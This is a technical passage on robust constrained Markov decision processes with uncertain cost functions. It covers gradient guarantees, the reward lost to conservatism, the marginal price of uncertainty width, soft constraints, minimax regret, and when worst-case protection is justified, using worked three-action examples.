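Most of these difficulties disappear if the transition probabilities are known, because strong duality then holds and the gradients can't cause the method to get stuck. Kitamura and colleagues prove that, for any closed and bounded set of cost functions, a gradient method finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case cost after about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ updates. They assume that the process can start in every state.

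The theorem also covers the largest of several such costs. It therefore restores the guarantee for EpiRC-PGS's inner problem and applies to Ganguly and colleagues' combined function, if the designer uses projected steps. Each update is simple:

1. Compute the current policy's occupancy measure.
2. Find the cost function in the set that is worst for it, usually from a formula.
3. Compute $Q$ for the requirement with the largest overrun, using that cost function if the requirement is the uncertain budget, and take a step.

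A Lagrangian method also works, but the designer has to average the occupancy measures of its successive policies. In the experiment with a single known model, this led to a near-optimal policy, while averaging the policies' action probabilities did not. Suppose one policy spends 90% of its time in a state and always takes action $a$ there, and another spends 10% of its time there and always takes $b$. Averaging the action probabilities gives $a$ and $b$ equal weight, whereas averaging the occupancy measures results in taking $a$ 90% of the time in that state, which preserves the policies' average cost.

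For small problems, the linear and cone programs are still the better choice. The bound on the number of gradient updates contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{36}$ at $\gamma=0.99$. The bound shows that the number of updates is polynomial, but it is too large to help predict running time.

Protection against unlisted harms makes the bound even worse, because a rare action can have a very high cost, up to 100 for action C in the three-action example. The theorem assumes costs of at most 1, so the designer has to divide all costs and $\varepsilon$ by 100. At a rate of $\varepsilon^{-4}$, this means 100 million times as many updates. The linear program, by contrast, only needs an upper limit on each unknown.

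RRPO, RNPG, EpiRC-PGS and the average-cost method all treat the cost functions as known and include only transition models in the uncertainty set. Their guarantees don't cover a harm missing from the cost functions, however large that set is.

The garbage-collection task is the closest to a test of an uncertain cost. A robot collects rubbish in a city where a random 40% of the blocks become hazardous, with a new selection each time. But the robot trains and runs under the same random process, so it can learn the average danger of each block. A test of unlisted costs would need to evaluate the trained policy on a harm absent from training, such as damage to blocks that had always been safe. The experiments with RNPG and EpiRC-PGS include no such test.

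## What the protection costs in performance

A robust budget usually costs reward, and critics who call a method conservative mean that it costs too much. If $c^*$ is the true cost function and $\rho_{\mathcal U}$ is the occupancy measure of the best policy for the set $\mathcal U$, the conservatism of that policy is

$$\max_{\rho\,:\,\sum\rho c^*\le D}\ \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)\;-\;\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\mathcal U}(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

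The performance loss is the reward the agent gives up relative to the best policy under the true cost. It can't be negative if $\mathcal U$ contains $c^*$, because the robust policy then meets the true budget. The designer can't compute the loss without knowing $c^*$. But if the true cost is never below the nominal cost, the best reward in the nominal problem is at least as high as in the true one, so the gap between the nominal optimum and the robust policy's reward is an upper bound on the loss.

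### Where the reward goes

Suppose one of the three actions in the running example costs up to 0.2 more than its nominal cost, and the designer doesn't know which. In fact it is A, which costs the full 0.2 extra. The budget is 0.5.

| What the designer plans for | Best reward |
|---|---|
| The true costs | 5.0 |
| An extra 0.2 on one unknown action | 4.0 |
| An extra 0.2 on every action at once | 3.0 |
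| An extra 0.25 on every action at once | 2.0 |

The drop from 5 to 4 comes from the worst-case criterion itself. The set is exactly right, but the policy has to stay within budget even if the extra cost falls on C. If it had fallen on C, 4.0 would have been the best possible reward, and the criterion would not have reduced it. The drop from 4 to 3 comes from allowing errors to occur together when they never would, and the drop from 3 to 2 comes from a set wider than the real uncertainty. The amount attributed to each of these last two causes depends on the order in which they are introduced. Widening the allowance to 0.25 while it still applies to only one action lowers the reward from 4.0 to 3.71, and then letting the errors occur together lowers it by another 1.71, to 2.0.

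Some of the loss from the worst-case criterion can be avoided without weakening the protection, because policies that tie in the worst case can perform differently under other models. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. One action reaches a rewarding state with probability $\xi$ and another with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ lies between 0 and 0.5. At $\xi=0$ neither action earns any reward, so the worst-case criterion ranks them equally. At $\xi=0.25$, with a discount factor of 0.9, the total rewards are 2.9 and 4.5. Abate and colleagues therefore look for an optimal robust policy that is not dominated, meaning that no other policy does at least as well under every model and better under some. They prove that one always exists for $s$-rectangular sets and compute it with little extra work.

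Their results concern uncertain transitions, but two policies within a robust budget can also earn the same reward, and the linear program may return the one with the higher cost. The designer can then solve a second program that keeps the reward and the robust constraint and minimises the cost under one function from the interior of the uncertainty set. No other policy with the same reward can match or lower the resulting policy's cost under every function in the set and have a strictly lower cost under some. Because a policy's cost is linear in the cost function, such a policy would also have a lower cost under the interior function.

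### The marginal price of width

Let the error set be $w\,\mathcal E$, where $w$ is its width and $\mathcal E$ its shape, and let $V(w)$ be the best reward. When the transitions are known, strong duality gives

$$V(w)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_\rho\Big\{\sum\rho\,r-\lambda\Big(\sum\rho\,\bar c+w\,h_{\mathcal E}(\rho)-D\Big)\Big\}.$$

A small increase in $w$ changes the expression in braces by $-\lambda h_{\mathcal E}(\rho)$ per unit. The optimal $\rho$ and $\lambda$ also change, but at an optimum this has no first-order effect. So if both are unique,

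$$V'(w)=-\lambda^*\,h_{\mathcal E}(\rho^*).$$

As the uncertainty set widens, the optimal reward falls at a rate equal to the Lagrange multiplier on the cost budget times the worst-case cost error per unit of width. The multiplier gives the reward lost per unit of cost, and the support function of the uncertainty set gives the worst-case error per unit of width.

In the three-action example, suppose every cost may be up to $1+\kappa$ times its nominal value. The robust constraint then limits the nominal cost to $0.5/(1+\kappa)$. Once that limit binds, the agent mixes A and C and earns $10/(1+\kappa)-3$.

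| $\kappa$ | Best reward | Multiplier | Worst-case error per unit of $\kappa$ | Marginal price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 16 | 0.40 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.67 | 13.3 | 0.33 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 8 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| Above 1.5 | No permitted policy | – | – | – |

At $\kappa = 0.25$, the reward lost per unit increase in $\kappa$ jumps from zero to 6.4, and the table shows the higher value. This rate then falls as $\kappa$ increases, because the agent shifts towards A, which has the smallest proportional error. Reducing $\kappa$ from 0.35 to 0.25 raises the reward by 0.59, compared with only 0.26 for a reduction from 1 to 0.9.

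By contrast, an equal allowance of $w$ for every action has the same effect as lowering the budget by $w$. The best reward is a concave function of the budget, so the marginal loss of reward never falls as $w$ grows. Here the allowance doesn't reduce the best reward until $w$ reaches 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.3 it reduces the reward by 20 per unit of $w$, and above 0.3 no policy meets the budget.

### Free, costly and infeasible

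Both ends of the costly range are easy to find. If $\rho_0$ is the optimal policy for the nominal cost, protection is free up to a width of

$$\frac{D-\sum\rho_0\,\bar c}{h_{\mathcal E}(\rho_0)},$$

which is $(0.5-0.4)/0.4=0.25$ in the example. The largest width that any policy can withstand is the maximum of the same ratio over all $\rho$. Always playing A attains it, at $(0.5-0.2)/0.2=1.5$.

These ranges help interpret results from other problems. Chow and colleagues' simulated robots had no visible free range. Their success rate fell at the smallest error budget tested, probably because the nominal policy already used the whole deadline. In Varagapriya's machine replacement problem, the working cost rose with the width of the transition intervals until no stationary policy could meet the budget. A ratio limit of 1 or more has no infeasible range. A single reported loss, such as a 5% drop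 in reward, is hard to interpret unless the reader also knows how close the width was to either end of the costly range.

When no policy meets the budget, the designer can inspect the cost function that proves the problem infeasible. Suppose any two of the three actions may each cost 0.4 extra. The smallest worst-case cost is then 0.567. The cost function that proves this assigns exactly that cost to all three actions, so no policy can do better. If the designer finds this function implausible, the uncertainty set is too wide or has the wrong shape. If the designer finds it plausible, the problem needs a larger budget, better information or different actions.

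### Limiting how many errors occur together

In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2001) address the loss from joint errors in ordinary linear programs. An older approach, from the early 1970s, protected against every error at once. Theirs lets the designer adjust the level of caution. The constraint must hold if any $\Gamma$ of the uncertain coefficients take their worst values, and a probability bound covers the case where more of them change. For $n$ independent errors, each distributed symmetrically around zero within its limits, that bound is

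$$\Pr(\text{constraint fails})\le e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}.$$

This follows from expressing each error as a share of its limit and weighting it by how much it matters to the constraint. The protected total is the sum of the $\Gamma$ largest weights. Dividing by the smallest of these shows that the constraint can fail only if a sum of $n$ independent errors, each between −1 and 1, exceeds $\Gamma$. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this. At 5% risk, it is enough to protect against 25 errors out of 100, or 245 out of 10,000. The share that needs protection shrinks as the number of independent errors grows.

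With known transitions, a CMDP with an uncertain cost is a linear program with uncertain coefficients in a single row, so the whole result carries over. The number $n$ counts only the state-action pairs that the policy uses, but for $n$ below 6, as in the three-action example, the bound still requires protection against every error. The errors must also be independent, which rules out errors with a common cause, such as a wet floor. Delays that lie between zero and a limit aren't symmetric around the nominal cost, so the designer must first move the nominal cost to the middle of each interval.

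The result doesn't carry over to uncertain transitions, because a policy then has no single occupancy measure.

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, limit the number of states whose parameters deviate from their nominal values. If deviations are independent and have a total expected number $m$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the number of deviating states is at most

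$$m+\tfrac13\ln\tfrac1\delta\Big(1+\sqrt{1+\tfrac{18\,m}{\ln(1/\delta)}}\Big).$$

With 100 states that each deviate with probability 5%, this gives 11 deviations at 95% confidence, compared with the exact binomial figure of 9. An uncertainty set built this way contains the true parameters with 95% probability, so its guarantee covers every policy at once.

Mannor and colleagues show that planning against these sets is NP-hard in general, even if the parameters of each state vary only along a line segment, but takes polynomial time if only the rewards are uncertain. The same is true of uncertain costs, because the support function is the sum of the $K$ largest errors, where $K$ is the number of deviations allowed. If the deviations in the example apply to single actions and each adds 0.2 to the cost, the best reward is 5 for $K=0$, 4.0 for $K=1$, 3.6 for $K=2$ and 3.0 for $K=3$.

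Another version is tractable with uncertain transitions. It limits the number of time steps with a deviation, and the agent observes each deviation after it happens. The state then includes the number of deviations remaining, so backward induction can solve the problem. This suits a helicopter pilot who can see a storm, but not an owner who never learns how fast the machine wears. Neither version includes a cost budget.

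The errors often share a cause, such as a lubricant that affects a machine at every age. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) gives the example of patients whose genetics affect their transitions between many health conditions, and *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) likewise criticises rectangular sets as conservative. Linking the errors doesn't always recover lost reward, though. According to Grand-Clément, several sets that look coupled are equivalent to their rectangular extensions for policy evaluation.

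Another way to keep errors linked is to list complete scenarios. Adulyasak, Varakantham and colleagues do this for disaster rescue in *Solving Uncertain MDPs with Objectives that are Separable over Instantiations*. In their example, the collapse of one part of a building raises the risk for the parts next to it. For an uncertain cost, each scenario adds one linear constraint. The designer gives up protection against any combination that is neither a listed scenario nor an average of listed scenarios.

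### Soft constraints

A soft constraint lets the agent exceed the budget but subtracts a penalty $\mu$ from its reward for each unit of worst-case overrun. The problem then always has a solution. If some policy meets the hard budget and $\mu$ is at least as large as that budget's Lagrange multiplier, the hard and soft problems have the same optimal value. With a smaller $\mu$, the agent exceeds the budget whenever the extra reward is greater than the penalty.

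A fixed penalty can protect unevenly. In the example with $\mu=10$, the agent always plays C for $\kappa$ between 0.25 and 1, and its worst-case cost climbs to 0.8. For $\kappa$ between 1 and 1.5, it keeps to the budget because the multiplier has fallen below 10. Widening the set slightly can therefore eliminate a large overrun. Above 1.5, the agent always plays A, the lowest-cost action.

A budget that grows with the size of the error gives the designer more control. Suppose the agent must stay within 0.5 for errors up to 25%, and within 0.75 if costs double. The second requirement limits the nominal cost to 0.375, so the best reward is 4.5, compared with 2.0 under a hard budget of 0.5 at $\kappa=1$. The semi-infinite CMDP described earlier allows this because each cost function can have its own budget. In return, the designer explicitly accepts that the agent may exceed the original budget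 by half if costs double.

### Minimax regret

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, study a reward function known only to lie in a set $\mathcal R$. Instead of maximising the worst-case reward, they minimise the largest regret,

$$\min_{\rho}\ \max_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\max_{\rho'}\sum\rho'\,r-\sum\rho\,r\Big\},$$

where the regret is the shortfall from the best policy for the true reward. A worst-case planner worries about reward functions under which every policy does badly. Under minimax regret, a bad outcome counts against a policy only if another policy would have done better.

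Minimizing the maximum regret doesn't help with a hard budget. If the policy must stay within budget for every cost function in the set, its reward is the same whichever one is true, so the policy with the smallest maximum regret is the permitted policy with the highest reward. Regret makes a difference only if the designer penalizes cost in the objective and allows the policy to exceed the budget.

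Suppose each unit of cost lowers an action's value by 10, and one action, but we don't know which, has a cost 0.4 above its nominal cost. At nominal costs, the net values of A, B and C are −1, −1 and 1. The extra cost lowers the affected action's value by another 4. The table compares the two criteria.

| Criterion | Probability of C | Reward before cost | Worst net value | Largest regret | Worst-case cost |
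|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | 1/3 | 2.67 | −1.67 | 2.67 | 0.43 |
| Minimax regret | 2/3 | 3.83 | −2.33 | 1.33 | 0.62 |

Both policies divide the remaining probability equally between A and B. The minimax regret policy halves the largest regret and earns more reward, but its worst-case cost exceeds 0.5.

Minimax regret is also harder to compute. Dynamic programming would let the opponent choose a different reward function at each stage, so Regan and Boutilier use a method like the earlier one that added one cost at a time. Each round takes a lot of computation because finding the reward function with the highest regret requires an integer variable for every state-action pair. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, also by Regan and Boutilier, reduces the computation by considering only policies that are optimal for some reward in the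 set. There are usually too many of these policies, so in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier add and remove them as they learn more about the reward. Adulyasak and colleagues note that when the transitions are also uncertain, regret methods work only on small problems.

### Shrinking the set

Measuring the costs more often recovers lost reward without weakening the guarantee. Suppose cost measurements lie between 0 and 1, their averages are close to the nominal costs, and the designer wants all three upper limits to hold with 95% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, $n$ measurements of each action require an allowance of $\sqrt{\ln 60/(2n)}$. With fewer than 23 measurements of each action, no policy is permitted. The best reward is 2.95 with 50 measurements and 4.14 with 100. It reaches 5 with 205, and more measurements do not increase it under this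 budget.

The formula for the lost reward also shows which costs are most useful to measure. With independent intervals, raising the upper limit for one state-action pair lowers the best reward by $\lambda\rho(s,a)$ per unit, so information is most useful for pairs that the policy visits often. Regan and Boutilier use a similar rule for unknown rewards, asking people yes-or-no questions such as whether a reward is at least $b$, where $b$ is the middle of its interval. One of their rules picks the widest interval. Another multiplies each width by how often either the current policy or the opponent's alternative policy visits the pair, since a question about a pair that neither policy visits is unlikely to reduce the regret.

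The price formula is reliable only for small changes. At $\kappa=0.5$ with independent intervals, the agent mixes A and C and earns 3.67. It never plays B, so the formula assigns zero value to information about B. But if the designer learned that B costs exactly 0.3, the agent could mix B and C and earn 4.0. Learning the exact cost of A would also raise the reward to 4.0, and learning the exact cost of C would raise it to 5.

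Measurement may show that C's cost is 0.6, in which case the best reward stays at 3.67 but the designer knows that the caution was justified. Measuring an action's cost usually requires taking the action, which may be unacceptable for the costs that matter most.

### When the worst case is worth paying for

Adulyasak and colleagues attribute the conservatism of worst-case planning mainly to its assumption that the worst case can be terminal. That assumption is right for some harms, because after an irreversible one the designer may have no chance to correct the policy. If the harm is reversible, the designer can run the agent, notice that costs are too high and change the policy, so a wrong estimate leads to a few bad steps.

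The strength of this argument depends on the stakes. Suppose an agent runs for 100 steps, and the designer is choosing between always playing C, which earns 500, and the robust policy for $\kappa=0.5$, which earns 367. With probability $p$ the costs really are 50% higher, and always playing C then causes an immediate, irreversible loss $L$ and earns nothing. The robust policy has the higher expected value if

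$$p>\frac{133}{500+L}.$$

If the only loss is the agent's own future reward, $L$ is zero and $p$ has to exceed 27%. With $L=10{,}000$, $p$ only has to exceed 1.3%. Few designers could show that an error they have never observed has a probability below 1.3%, so a worst-case set is easiest to justify when $L$ is this large. Even with the set, the agent can still cause the harm, because the budget limits only the expected cost. A budget of 0.5 per step allows a harm of 10,000 once every 20,000 steps on average.

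A worst-case set is hardest to defend when it rules out every useful action. The program then returns no policy, but someone still has to run the factory or treat the patient, and may do so with no guarantee. At $\kappa=1.6$, always playing A has a worst-case cost of 0.52, which exceeds the budget of 0.5. The reference policy, which represents what people already do, has a worst-case cost of 0.55, so rejecting the agent in favour of current practice would mean a higher worst-case cost than letting it always play A.
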